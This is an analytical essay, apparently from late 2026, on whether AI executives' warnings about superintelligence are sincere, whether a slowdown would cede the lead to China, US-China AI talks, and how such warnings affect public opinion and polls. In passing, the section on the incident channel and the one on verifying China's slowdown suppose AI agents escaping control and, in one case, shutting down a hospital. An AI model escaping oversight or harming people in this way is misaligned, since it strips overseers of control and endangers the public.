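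Voters saw little of the argument over AI in the super PACs' advertisements. Leading the Future's network praised a Democrat in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA" and a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior" (Koltai, 2026, *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*).

Anthropic's spending is consistent with Amodei's statements, but Brockman's donations are harder to reconcile with his. In November he co-signed a memo calling for limits on superintelligence, after he and his wife had given $25 million to a network that tries to elect opponents of strict rules. The donations are personal, and he could argue that one federal law would set better limits than fifty state laws. But the network's best-known target wrote a law on frontier safety, and Brockman now asks for shared standards on the same subject.

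### Share sales and warnings as advertising

Amodei published his September essay after Anthropic had submitted a confidential draft of its share prospectus, so he had a commercial audience as well as a political one. Outlook India found no evidence that he had timed the essay to help the offering. The shares went on sale in November at $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78, according to WLRN's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

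Anthropic's seven founders sold more than 23 million shares in the offering, worth about $1.9 billion. Each still has over $20 billion in the company, and they have promised 80 per cent of their holdings to charity. If the share price rises by 1 per cent, a founder with $20 billion gains $200 million and keeps $40 million of it after the gift. The pledge therefore weakens the financial motive but does not remove it, and it does not affect the wish for power or reputation. The founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes, though a separate trust can elect or remove most of the board, according to The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO as it breaks records* (2026).

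A slowdown could raise or lower Anthropic's share price. The company has committed about $900 billion to computing power and needs fast growth to pay for it. Slowing down alone would put that growth at risk, but a joint slowdown would give Anthropic the benefits of a cartel.

Warnings in a prospectus are poor evidence of sincerity, because American companies can be sued if they sell shares without disclosing serious risks. An essay that calls for limits on the product goes well beyond this required disclosure.

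Huang thinks the warnings are advertising. He told a conference in September that the labs emphasised security because they planned to sell security products. "What better way to create demand than to create a problem?" he asked, according to Huang and Isaac. This is plausible for cybersecurity, because a bank that hears Claude can break into banks has a good reason to buy Claude and look for its own weaknesses before attackers do.

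Other warnings are much less useful as advertising. A manufacturer may boast that its car is dangerously fast, but not that the brakes may fail and nobody knows how to fix them. Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence is closer to the warning about brakes. Warnings can also bring unwelcome attention from the state, and a company that wanted only to impress customers is unlikely to have wanted June's order to withdraw its newest models.

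The warnings might still attract recruits who want to work on something important, as well as investors. The commentator Liron Shapira, whom Albergotti quotes, accepts that Anthropic's staff are sincerely worried, but says that a company known for safety makes it seem acceptable for anyone to build AI. If he is right, sincere warnings could help the company more than cynical ones.

### Judging the rule and judging the speaker

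In 1986 DuPont, the largest maker of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, announced its support for international limits on them. It was developing substitutes that it expected to sell. The treaty that followed in 1987 was still sound, and the ozone layer is recovering. Amodei's 60- to 90-day wait should likewise be judged by whether it would reduce the danger enough to justify its drawbacks, which anyone can examine without knowing what he hopes to gain.

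Motive matters more when the public can't check a claim. If Altman says an unreleased model behaves dangerously, outsiders have to rely on his word or an evaluator's. Because he would profit from being believed, they have good reason to ask for the evidence.

A company's support for a rule is evidence of sincerity only if a sincere company would be more likely to support it than a strategic one. Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to be sincere or strategic. Both kinds would probably endorse "sensible regulation", so that endorsement would not change the observer's estimate. But if a sincere company had an 80 per cent chance of backing a costly rule and a strategic one had a 20 per cent chance, the company's backing would raise the estimated probability that it is sincere from 50 to 80 per cent.

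Amodei's proposals differ in how much they would hurt Anthropic. A capability threshold would restrict the leading company first. If Anthropic reached it in March and could not satisfy the regulator until September, a rival three months behind would reach it in June and could also proceed in September, so Anthropic would lose its lead. A fixed wait after each model would leave the companies in much the same order, and export controls on chips would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Supporting a threshold is therefore better evidence of sincerity than supporting either of the other two proposals, provided that Anthropic still supports the threshold once an agency has proposed numbers.

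Liability is another useful test, because companies that do more harm pay more. Townhall's September article complained that Amodei's first essay did not address it. In his November essay, he proposed keeping developers liable. Consistency over time also matters. Amodei asked the Senate for a testing and auditing regime in 2023, when Anthropic was small and the cost would have burdened it more than Google.

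OpenAI's leaders have given the public less evidence to judge them by, because their memo names no limit that would bind the company today. Brockman could easily provide some by asking Leading the Future's network, which reported having $34 million shortly before the election, to support the next candidate who writes a frontier safety law.

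## Whether slowing down would give China the lead

Amodei and Altman could be sincere and still be wrong about China. Trump wants to keep the American lead and thinks a slowdown would give it away. Amodei agrees that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world" (quoted in TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*), but he thinks the industry can slow down without the US losing its lead.

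Part of this dispute is arithmetic. If American developers are *L* months ahead, a slowdown delays them by *D* months, and other measures delay Chinese developers by *C* months, then

new lead = *L* − *D* + *C*

A three-month delay would cut a seven-month lead over China to four months if nothing slowed China. All three numbers are uncertain, though researchers have at least tried to measure the initial lead.

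### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI, a research institute, found that the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and December 2025, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months. Its researchers combined models' scores on many tests into one index. For each day, they measured how long it had been since the best American model scored no higher than the best Chinese model did that day, counting scores within a point as equal.

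Epoch AI compared open models with closed ones for January to May 2026, which is close to comparing China with the United States because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open. Open models lagged by four months on average when they counted as having caught up unless the closed model was better by a statistically clear margin, and by six months when they had to score higher outright. The average difference in scores was 8 points, or about seven months of progress at the rate of about 14 points a year that Epoch AI gives for the frontier. All these figures may be too low, because open models do worse on private tests and American labs don't always release their best models.

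DeepSeek's own results put its V4 Pro model about two months behind the American frontier, but the US government's testing centre, then called CAISI, put it about eight months behind (CAISI, 2026). Private tests made a large difference to the assessment. The model matched OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a published mathematics contest, with 96 per cent, but scored 44 per cent to GPT-5.5's 78 on an unpublished test of rewriting programs in other programming languages. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, released in June, performed as well overall as an American model from six months earlier and as well on cyber tasks as one from four months earlier.

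The UK's AI Security Institute also compared models on cyber tasks and put the best Chinese open models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. A joint British and American test of Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing start-up Moonshot, found a wider gap. ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed* reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent at exploiting software flaws, while top American models averaged 76.2. However, GPT-5.5 scored only 40.7 per cent when CAISI gave it the same test, less than three months after its April release. American models may therefore have gained much of that advantage within months.

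The newest estimates of the gap are somewhat larger. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, from late November, cites an Epoch AI report that put Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, and suggests the gap could reach nine months.

Some reports give the gap as a percentage, which makes it sound much smaller. In October an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence put Chinese models only 3 per cent behind, because DeepSeek's latest model scored 81.1 on a benchmark where Anthropic's scored 83.4 (Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*). Stanford's AI Index gave a similar figure of 2.7 per cent in April, according to Caixin Global (2026). But when the best models are close to full marks, six months of progress may add only two or three points, so a 3 per cent gap could still mean a lag of six months.

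### What a given delay would cost

The table uses the lowest, middle and highest of the independent estimates and assumes that nothing slows China. A minus sign means that China would lead.

| Delay to every American developer | 4-month lead | 7-month lead | 9-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 2.6 | 5.6 | 7.6 |
| 90 days | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Six months | −2 | 1 | 3 |
| One year | −8 | −5 | −3 |
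| Two years | −20 | −17 | −15 |

The first two rows exaggerate how far Anthropic's postponement and Amodei's 90-day wait would set American developers back if all of them adopted these measures, because other research would continue. However, the 90-day wait would recur with each new generation of models. The United States would probably still be ahead after delays of this size, but not after the "extra year or two" that Amodei hopes to gain, unless something also slowed China.

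If American developers worked at half speed for two years, they would make one year of progress. Chinese developers, starting seven months behind, would catch up if they made 19 months of progress in those two years. For the United States to stay ahead, other measures would have to slow Chinese developers by more than a fifth. Keeping the full seven-month lead would require slowing them by half.

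### Computing power and copying

A short lag on benchmarks does not mean that China has nearly as much computing power as the United States. Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained Grok 4, released in July 2025, with about 5 × 10^26 operations. DeepSeek trained V3.2, released that December, with about 4 × 10^24, less than a hundredth as many, and V3.2 scored within a point of Grok 4 on the index. Epoch AI labels the Grok figure speculative, but even if it is ten times too high, DeepSeek used less than a tenth of the computing. Developers keep finding ways to train models with less computing, so a follower can match last year's models with a fraction of the operations they took to train.

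Computing power still matters after a model is trained, because a country with ten times the chips can run ten times as many copies of it. As AI takes over more of the research, those copies could find improvements that a country running fewer would miss. So even if a slowdown erased the American lead on benchmarks, American developers would still have the chips to try to regain it. Those chips would help less if being a few months ahead were enough for China to make its lead permanent.

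Chinese developers also save effort through distillation, which means training their own models on a stronger model's answers to many questions. On 8 September, the FBI and two other US agencies accused them of aggressively distilling American models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Several leading Chinese labs deny that their progress depends on it.

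The more Chinese developers depend on American models, the less a slowdown would shorten the American lead, because they would have less to copy. If each month of American delay slowed China by half a month, a year's delay would shorten the lead by six months instead of twelve. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much an American delay would slow China. Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation in October, which may widen the lead for now. But a Chinese lab that learned to do without American models would not slow down when American labs did.

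### Amodei's answer and the chip bills

Amodei wants to use export controls on chips to delay China's AI development. In his November essay, he asks Washington to seek cooperation with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

There is some evidence that controls work. Chinese developers have been renting restricted chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for some of these arrangements (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reports that Z.ai has delayed its release schedule because it has fewer advanced chips.

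A former congressman argues in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that export controls backfire. He voted in 1998 to treat commercial satellites as munitions, and foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts. Huawei, the largest Chinese maker of AI chips, shipped 572,000 of them in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. He may be right about the long run, but new chip factories take years to build, and Amodei needs the controls to work for only a year or two.

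Trump's chip policy is hard to reconcile with his worry about losing the lead to China. In December 2025 his administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by May the administration had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, about one and a half times what Huawei shipped in half a year. None of the approved chips had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since stopped H200 shipments to China.

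Congress is now close to tightening the rules through three bills attached to the annual defence act:

- The AI OVERWATCH Act, as introduced, would give Congress 30 days to block certain export licences. It would do so by joint resolution, which a president can veto. A version that circulated in November would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or renting them to it remotely.
- The Chip Security Act targets smuggling, partly by making it possible to trace where a chip has gone.
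- The MATCH Act would press American allies to stop selling China the machines that make chips.

Support for the bills grew in November after allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer of Nvidia, had helped to supply restricted chips to China. By mid-November the administration had commented on the bills but not endorsed them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that on 3 December the last committee chairman whose consent was needed agreed to include all three bills in the defence act. Both chambers still had to pass the act, as they have every year for half a century.

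### Beijing's response

Beijing dismissed Amodei's September essay as coming from a "Cold War playbook". Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said fearmongering and confrontation "will only disrupt the process of global AI governance and serve no one's interests". Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, as calling the essay an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies".

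Amodei wants China to accept limits on AI while America withholds chips, so Beijing would be agreeing to stay behind. Export controls on chips had already derailed talks in Switzerland in 2024. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports, citing four people who were there, that the Chinese delegates treated American fears of runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said that Chinese officials see any American proposal for limits "as being a trap". Export controls may therefore make a slowdown safer for the United States but an agreement with China harder to reach.

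Chinese officials do worry about AI. In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned of political rumours spread with deepfakes and of hackers using Claude and GPT to find software flaws (Sowetan's *As world debates AI risks, China closes tech gap with US* (2026)). These dangers come mostly from people misusing AI. A national framework from September 2025 also lists loss of human control as a risk, but the framework is not binding.

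China's binding rules on what chatbots may tell the public are stricter than America's. Since August 2023, a company whose generative AI service could influence public opinion has had to pass a security assessment. The rules exempt models that a company does not offer to the Chinese public, so they do little to slow training or internal use, the activities that worry Amodei most. In July 2025, China proposed a world AI cooperation organisation and emphasised sharing the technology with poorer countries, but it has not proposed a limit on the pace of development.

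### The dialogue and the incident channel

Trump and Xi Jinping nevertheless agreed in late September to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both governments' announcements, which differ mainly in what they call the talks. Washington calls them the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", because Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a term for AI of any kind, and Beijing calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both governments promised another exchange by the end of November.

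In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China were establishing the channel and expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). On 12 November, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) described the channel as still under development. There was no news by early December that it was operating.

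Each government has to learn of incidents itself before it can use the channel. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says both would need to make their big AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. Congress has not yet passed a law requiring such reports. The channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an escaped American AI agent shut down a hospital in Shanghai, a prompt warning might persuade Beijing that it was an accident. But the channel does not require either side to train its models more slowly.

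### What each side could check

The hardware limits in a treaty on AI development would be the easiest to verify. Few factories can make advanced chips, so inspectors could count the chips that leave them. Very large data centres are also hard to hide. Half a million chips draw 700 megawatts (about 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling), and satellite images can show the power lines and cooling equipment they need.

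Smaller sites would be much harder to find. The 20,000 chips that could reach the FRONTIER Act's threshold in under four months need only about 28 megawatts, which an ordinary data centre might use. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek V3.2 and several other leading Chinese models each took fewer than 10^25 operations to train. A treaty that used either the European or the proposed American threshold would therefore not have covered them. The same 20,000 chips could have trained DeepSeek V3.2 in about five days.

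Counting chips and tracking their location also doesn't show whether they are training a new model or answering customers' questions. To find out, inspectors would need the data centre's records or monitoring devices on its machines, and each country would fear that the other's inspectors would steal model weights. Better training methods are even harder to police, because researchers can memorise them and take them abroad.

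### What would show that China was slowing down too

A late Chinese model is not enough to show that China is slowing down for safety, because a shortage of chips could explain the delay, as it may at Z.ai. It would be better evidence if a Chinese developer had the chips to release a finished model but held it back to fix a safety problem. A binding Chinese rule on training or internal use would be stronger still, if outsiders could see a company obeying it. An offer to admit foreign inspectors to Chinese data centres in return for access to American ones would also be stronger evidence.

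Beijing would want the same evidence from Washington, but so far Trump has told it that America will not slow down. The incident channel would allow an easier first test. If a Chinese AI agent escaped and Beijing reported it before anyone abroad noticed, Washington would have some reason to trust what Beijing said about larger matters.

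## How executives' statements shape the public's view of the risk

A voter who hears Amodei warn about superintelligence can't verify the warning herself, so she has to decide how far to believe him. In March 2026 Sacks complained that the heads of AI companies were "scaring the bejeezus out of the public", according to Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026). Several of those executives privately feared a movement to ban AI before the 2028 election. Both worries assume that executives strongly influence opinion, which is hard to demonstrate. Experiments show that warnings about AI raise people's concern somewhat, but few have tested whether a warning has a different effect when it comes from an executive.

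### Why people might believe a warning

A warning can affect people just by drawing their attention to an event. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that most focus group participants had never heard of the attack on Hugging Face, weeks after OpenAI disclosed it. Someone who first learned of it from Amodei's September essay may have been frightened by the attack itself and little influenced by his opinion of it.

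An executive's authority can also make a warning more believable. Most people cannot judge whether engineers will be able to control a future model, so they defer to those who build models. Even a competitor may defer. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, said that American labs with "massive computing power" may perceive a kind of risk that Chinese developers cannot, according to TimesLIVE.

People who follow politics casually often learn what to think of a new issue from their party's leaders. When Trump calls AI concerns a hoax, Republican voters learn where their party stands. Views of AI companies have also split along party lines. The Washington Times (2026) reported in May that Republicans and Democrats had held similar views of the companies in 2024, but that Democrats now had almost no favourable opinion of them, while Republicans' opinion had improved. A Democrat who hears Amodei's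 warning may therefore like the message but distrust him, while a Republican may trust him but dislike the message.

Finally, people tend to believe statements that seem to go against the speaker's interest. A restaurant owner who tells a customer to avoid the fish is easy to believe because she may lose a sale. AI executives who warn about their own technology also appear to be speaking against their interest, although a warning that puts off customers may still impress investors.

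### How much an interested warning is worth

Bayes' rule shows how much the speaker's incentives should affect a listener. Let D mean that the danger is real and W that the executive warns of it. Then

P(D | W) = P(W | D) × P(D) / [P(W | D) × P(D) + P(W | not D) × P(not D)]

Suppose a listener gives the danger a 10 per cent chance of being real, and thinks the executive would warn of it 90 per cent of the time if it were. If she thinks he would also warn 60 per cent of the time when there was no danger, because warnings pay, her estimate should rise to

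0.9 × 0.1 / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9) = 0.09 / 0.63, or about 14 per cent.

If she thinks he would give a false alarm only 10 per cent of the time, it should rise to 0.09 / 0.18, or 50 per cent.

If 100 of 1,000 possible dangers were real, two executives might each warn of 90 of them. An executive who profits from warnings might also warn of 540 imaginary dangers, so only 90 of his 630 warnings would be correct. If the other, who is reluctant to warn, warned of just 90 imaginary dangers, half of his 180 warnings would be correct.

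An executive who hires people already worried about AI and spends his days with them might sincerely warn of a danger that doesn't exist. To judge his warning, listeners need to know not only whether he is sincere but also whether he would have kept quiet if there were no danger.

Two reasonable people can hear the same warning and end up with risk estimates of 14 and 50 per cent. A listener who accepts Sacks's charge of regulatory capture should end up closer to 14 per cent, but the charge is no reason to go below the 10 per cent she started with. Her estimate should fall below that only if she thinks executives are more likely to warn when there is no danger than when there is.

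Several warnings are stronger evidence than one if the speakers judge independently. If three executives each gave false alarms 60 per cent of the time, and their errors were unrelated, their warnings together would raise the estimate from 10 to 27 per cent. The three frontier developers' statements of 30 November should raise it by less, because their leaders read one another's essays, face similar incentives and chose the same day to speak.

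Evidence that outsiders can check is more useful than another opinion. Anthropic announced that day that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack would take an impractical amount of computing power, but VandeHei and Allen report that it alarmed cryptographers enough that they formed an emergency review group. A company would be foolish to invent such a result, because experts could expose it. The claim is therefore believable whatever Anthropic's motives, but the result shows only that models are getting better at mathematics and code-breaking, not that people will lose control of them.

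### Reassurance from an interested expert

Huang's statement that the chance of disaster is 0 per cent deserves the same scrutiny. In TimesLIVE's fuller version, he was talking about 2030, so he was rejecting a date that Coxon and others had given for a catastrophe. Nvidia sells more chips when labs build faster, so Huang has at least as clear a reason to reassure the public as Amodei has to warn it.

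Suppose the same listener thinks Huang would deny the danger 95 per cent of the time if it were imaginary and 90 per cent if it were real. His denial should lower her estimate only from 10 to about 9.5 per cent. If she instead thinks he would deny a real danger just 10 per cent of the time, her estimate should fall to about 1 per cent. It should never fall to zero, because he could be wrong.

A listener learns more when the person denying the risk has less to gain from the denial. Senator Mark Warner, the vice-chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, dismissed much of the talk of doomsday while urging Congress to pass AI safety standards by the end of the year. Fear would help his legislation, so his scepticism goes somewhat against his interest. But he does not build models, so a listener might reasonably give his technical judgement less weight than Huang's or Amodei's.

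### Experiments that vary the warning

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments from 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines and opening lines about either AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ only in topic.

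In the first study, the headlines about existential risk raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a scale from 1 to 5, or 7 per cent of the range. The third study found a rise of 0.25 points on the same scale. It also used a ten-point scale, on which the rise was 0.31 points and no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing multiple hypotheses.

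Critics of the labs suspect that talk of extinction distracts people from harms such as biased software and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence of this. In their second study, the existential headlines lowered people's rating of the impact of present harms by 0.42 points out of ten. That result was borderline, and the larger third study did not replicate it. Participants thought present harms more likely than existential ones whatever they had read. Legislators may be easier to distract than the public, since a committee has time for only a few bills.

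Other experiments suggest that the effect of a warning depends on how long people spend on it and whether they also hear a reply. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) surveyed people before and after they read passages about AI. A passage about AI's dangers changed their perceptions substantially, while describing AI in human-like language made little difference.

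The research group AI Impacts tested arguments for existential risk on about 570 people and found a much smaller effect. According to a machine-written summary, PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, readers raised their estimates of the risk by an average of 1.3 per cent. When they also saw counterarguments, more of them lowered their estimates than raised them. The second result probably better reflects real conditions, because executives' warnings usually reach the public alongside replies from people like Sacks and Huang. The estimates also depended on whether people answered with a slider, buttons or a text box, which is a reason not to trust any single figure for the public's estimate of extinction risk.

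*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the largest change. It surveyed people at a Harvard talk and discussion about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Among the 89 who answered both before and after the event, the median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would end in extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 per cent. Of those who knew little about the subject, 60 per cent raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the self-described experts raised their estimates, and a fifth lowered them. The study had no control group, and people who choose to attend such an event are unlikely to be typical. Still, the contrast between newcomers and experts suggests that a warning has most effect on people who haven't heard the arguments before.

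A message that raises people's estimate of a danger may also fail to make them act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while existential risk did worst in every demographic group. An executive who mainly wanted to stir up the public would therefore do better to talk about unemployment, as Amodei also does.

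### Experiments that vary the messenger

All those studies varied what people read or heard. To learn whether the speaker matters, researchers have to give different people the same message attributed to different speakers.

*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an experiment with a representative sample of 2,142 Americans. Some participants read a text saying that AI either helps or harms the environment, attributed to either a scientist or a journalist, while others read nothing. They then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100. Those who had read nothing gave an average rating of 8.5. The table shows how far each message moved the rating from that average.

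| | From a scientist | From a journalist |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps the environment | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI harms the environment | −28.4 | −30.4 |

The content of the messages had a large effect, but who delivered them had almost no effect. Policy views shifted less than beliefs. The negative messages raised support for regulating AI companies by 5.4 points, from an average of about 42, on a scale of the same length. They also made people 10.5 points more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity in general, although the text concerned only energy and emissions.

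However, an executive has an obvious interest in the answer, unlike the scientist and the journalist. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested how much suspicion of a chatbot reduces its power to persuade. They had 2,144 Americans each talk to ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. Telling people beforehand that the chatbot was biased against their party cut its persuasive effect by 28 per cent. If the same were true of executives, accusing them of bias would leave almost three-quarters of their warnings' effect. People may judge an executive's bias differently from a chatbot's, though.

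In late July 2026, Engagious, a firm that tests political messages, played conservative and liberal focus groups a script that cited warnings by Musk, Altman and Amodei, while participants turned dials to show their reactions. Liberals found the warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the August sessions, the firm replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the attack on Hugging Face, and found that this had a "sizable persuasive effect".

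The firm rewrote other parts of the script between rounds, so this was not a controlled experiment. It also gives no sample size and was looking for arguments that would win support for guardrails. Still, two of its findings suggest that executives' warnings matter less to policy than one might expect. In the July groups, people supported six specific safety measures whether or not they feared a catastrophe. Participants also doubted optimistic claims that AI would bring miraculous gains in health, food production and the economy.

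Zhang (2026), in *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, ran the most direct test of whether the source of a warning matters, though in China. In April, 635 adults read a mock social-media post about an AI risk from one of six sources, including scientists, the government and AI companies. The dataset comes with a description of the design but no findings. With about 106 people per source, the experiment could reliably detect only fairly large differences. None of the American studies randomly varied whether an AI executive or someone else gave the warning.

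### Polls before and after September 2026

Most Americans were uneasy about AI well before Amodei's first essay. In a survey that ended in March, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 42 per cent expected AI to affect the country negatively over the next decade and 17 per cent expected a positive effect. In an Economist/YouGov poll in May, 71 per cent thought AI was moving too fast (Tech Newsday, *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*, 2026).

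The unease has also grown. Among adults under 30, the share who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 31 per cent in 2021 to 55 per cent in 2026, and the share who were more excited fell from 25 to 11 per cent, according to Pew Research Center figures reported in TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* (2026).

Three pollsters published results soon after the September warnings. From 24 to 28 September, AP-NORC (2026) asked 2,140 adults about the pace of AI development, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports their answers. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* covers an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s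 Handling* (2026) compares the group's surveys from September and early October.

| Poll | When | What it asked | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 17 February to 20 March | AI's effect on the United States over the next decade | 42% negative, 17% positive |
| Economist/YouGov | May | The pace of AI development | 71% too fast |
| Navigator Research | September | Opinion of AI | 42% favourable, 51% unfavourable |
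| AP-NORC | 24 to 28 September | The pace of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Navigator Research | 1 to 5 October | Opinion of AI | 46% favourable, 45% unfavourable |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos | October | Whether AI is good or bad for society | 57% bad, 42% good |

The figures of 71 per cent in May and 64 per cent in September came from different pollsters, who choose their samples and word their questions differently, so the difference does not show that people grew calmer. Navigator asked the same question twice and found that opinion of AI had improved, the opposite of what one would expect if Sacks's complaint were right, though any one pair of surveys can differ by several points through chance. People can also like AI and want it to develop more slowly. In the ABC poll, 50 per cent said AI was good for them personally, although most thought it was bad for society.

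The ABC poll also found that 73 per cent of Americans saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65 per cent that it would eliminate many jobs, and 33 per cent that it would cause human extinction. A third of the public is a large share to hold such an alarming belief, but more than twice as many saw a high risk of hacking, which AI agents had already done that summer.

Supporters of the two parties now differ on some of these questions. Forty per cent of Democrats and 24 per cent of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. About three-quarters of Democrats told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. A year earlier, Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* had found no such gap in general concern. This change would fit with voters following their parties' leaders, but Pew asked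 a different question, so the gap may be partly due to wording.

#### Whom people trust to set the rules

Americans want the government to act but doubt that it will do so well. In March, most told Annenberg that it was doing too little. In September, about eight in ten told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and almost as many wanted it to protect workers. Labow (2026) lists these as the public's top priorities in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. Slightly fewer than half gave the same importance to competing with China, which is Trump's main argument against slowing down.

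In late 2025 only 44 per cent of respondents to a Pew survey had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI effectively, while 47 per cent had little or none. In September 67 per cent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, and few thought either party had an advantage on the issue. In the Engagious focus groups, conservatives preferred specific rules to "more regulation" because they mistrusted bureaucracy, and some liberals expected companies to ignore the rules or officials to enforce them badly.

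People who distrust the government may also distrust the companies, and most of these polls did not ask people to choose between the two. These answers therefore don't suggest that people who distrust the government would rather leave safety to the companies.

### The November elections

On 3 November voters in ten states favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of 41 local measures on data centres, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, a small town in North Dakota, where voters rejected extra review of industrial projects. Ohio had 21 of the measures, and some early reports gave lower totals because counting had not finished, according to Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*.

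Some measures banned data centres outright and others paused approvals, in one case for 180 days. A common type capped a site's electricity demand at 25 megawatts. One Kansas measure imposed a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026).

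A 20,000-chip site could train a model covered by the FRONTIER Act, and it needs slightly more power than a 25-megawatt cap allows. Local voters have therefore set binding limits that can affect frontier developers, but a developer can build in another town or state, and most of the voters were probably not thinking about superintelligence. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) reports an August survey of 1,000 adults on why they opposed data centres. Twenty-eight per cent mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life and 10 per cent their utility bills. Only 13 per cent expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry.

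Exit polls show that the subject mattered to many voters. In NBC's poll, 23 per cent of voters called it "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent called it a "major" factor. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, say the question was about data centres, while Crowell & Moring say it covered AI and data centres together. In either case, a voter angry about her electricity bill and one afraid of extinction could have given the same answer. Voters could also call several issues major, and the economy and corruption ranked higher.

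CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) comes closer to separating opinions of AI from opinions of data centres. Most voters in its exit poll thought AI would do more harm than good, and those voters tended to oppose a data centre in their community. Their view of AI may have caused that opposition or resulted from it.

The votes to block data centres are especially poor evidence that executives' warnings persuaded anyone. Amodei and Altman want safer development, but they also need enormous data centres, so those votes went against their business interests.

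### Why the change cannot be credited to executives alone

Even a clear rise in concern after 12 September could have had several causes. Coxon had just resigned, and OpenAI's September pause made the news while AP-NORC was interviewing people. The campaigns were by then full of arguments about data centres. The executives' statements of 30 November came after the election and all of these polls, so the polls can't measure the effect of those statements.

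Fear for jobs also began long before the autumn. Gallup (2026) found during the summer that most Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next decade. Some had also noticed that AI was improving, as the share who said AI drives worse than people had fallen seven points since 2023. A Minnesota truck driver told the Associated Press that his main worry was self-driving trucks taking his job, then mentioned the film *Terminator*. His fears of unemployment and rogue machines do not obviously come from anything Amodei or Altman said.

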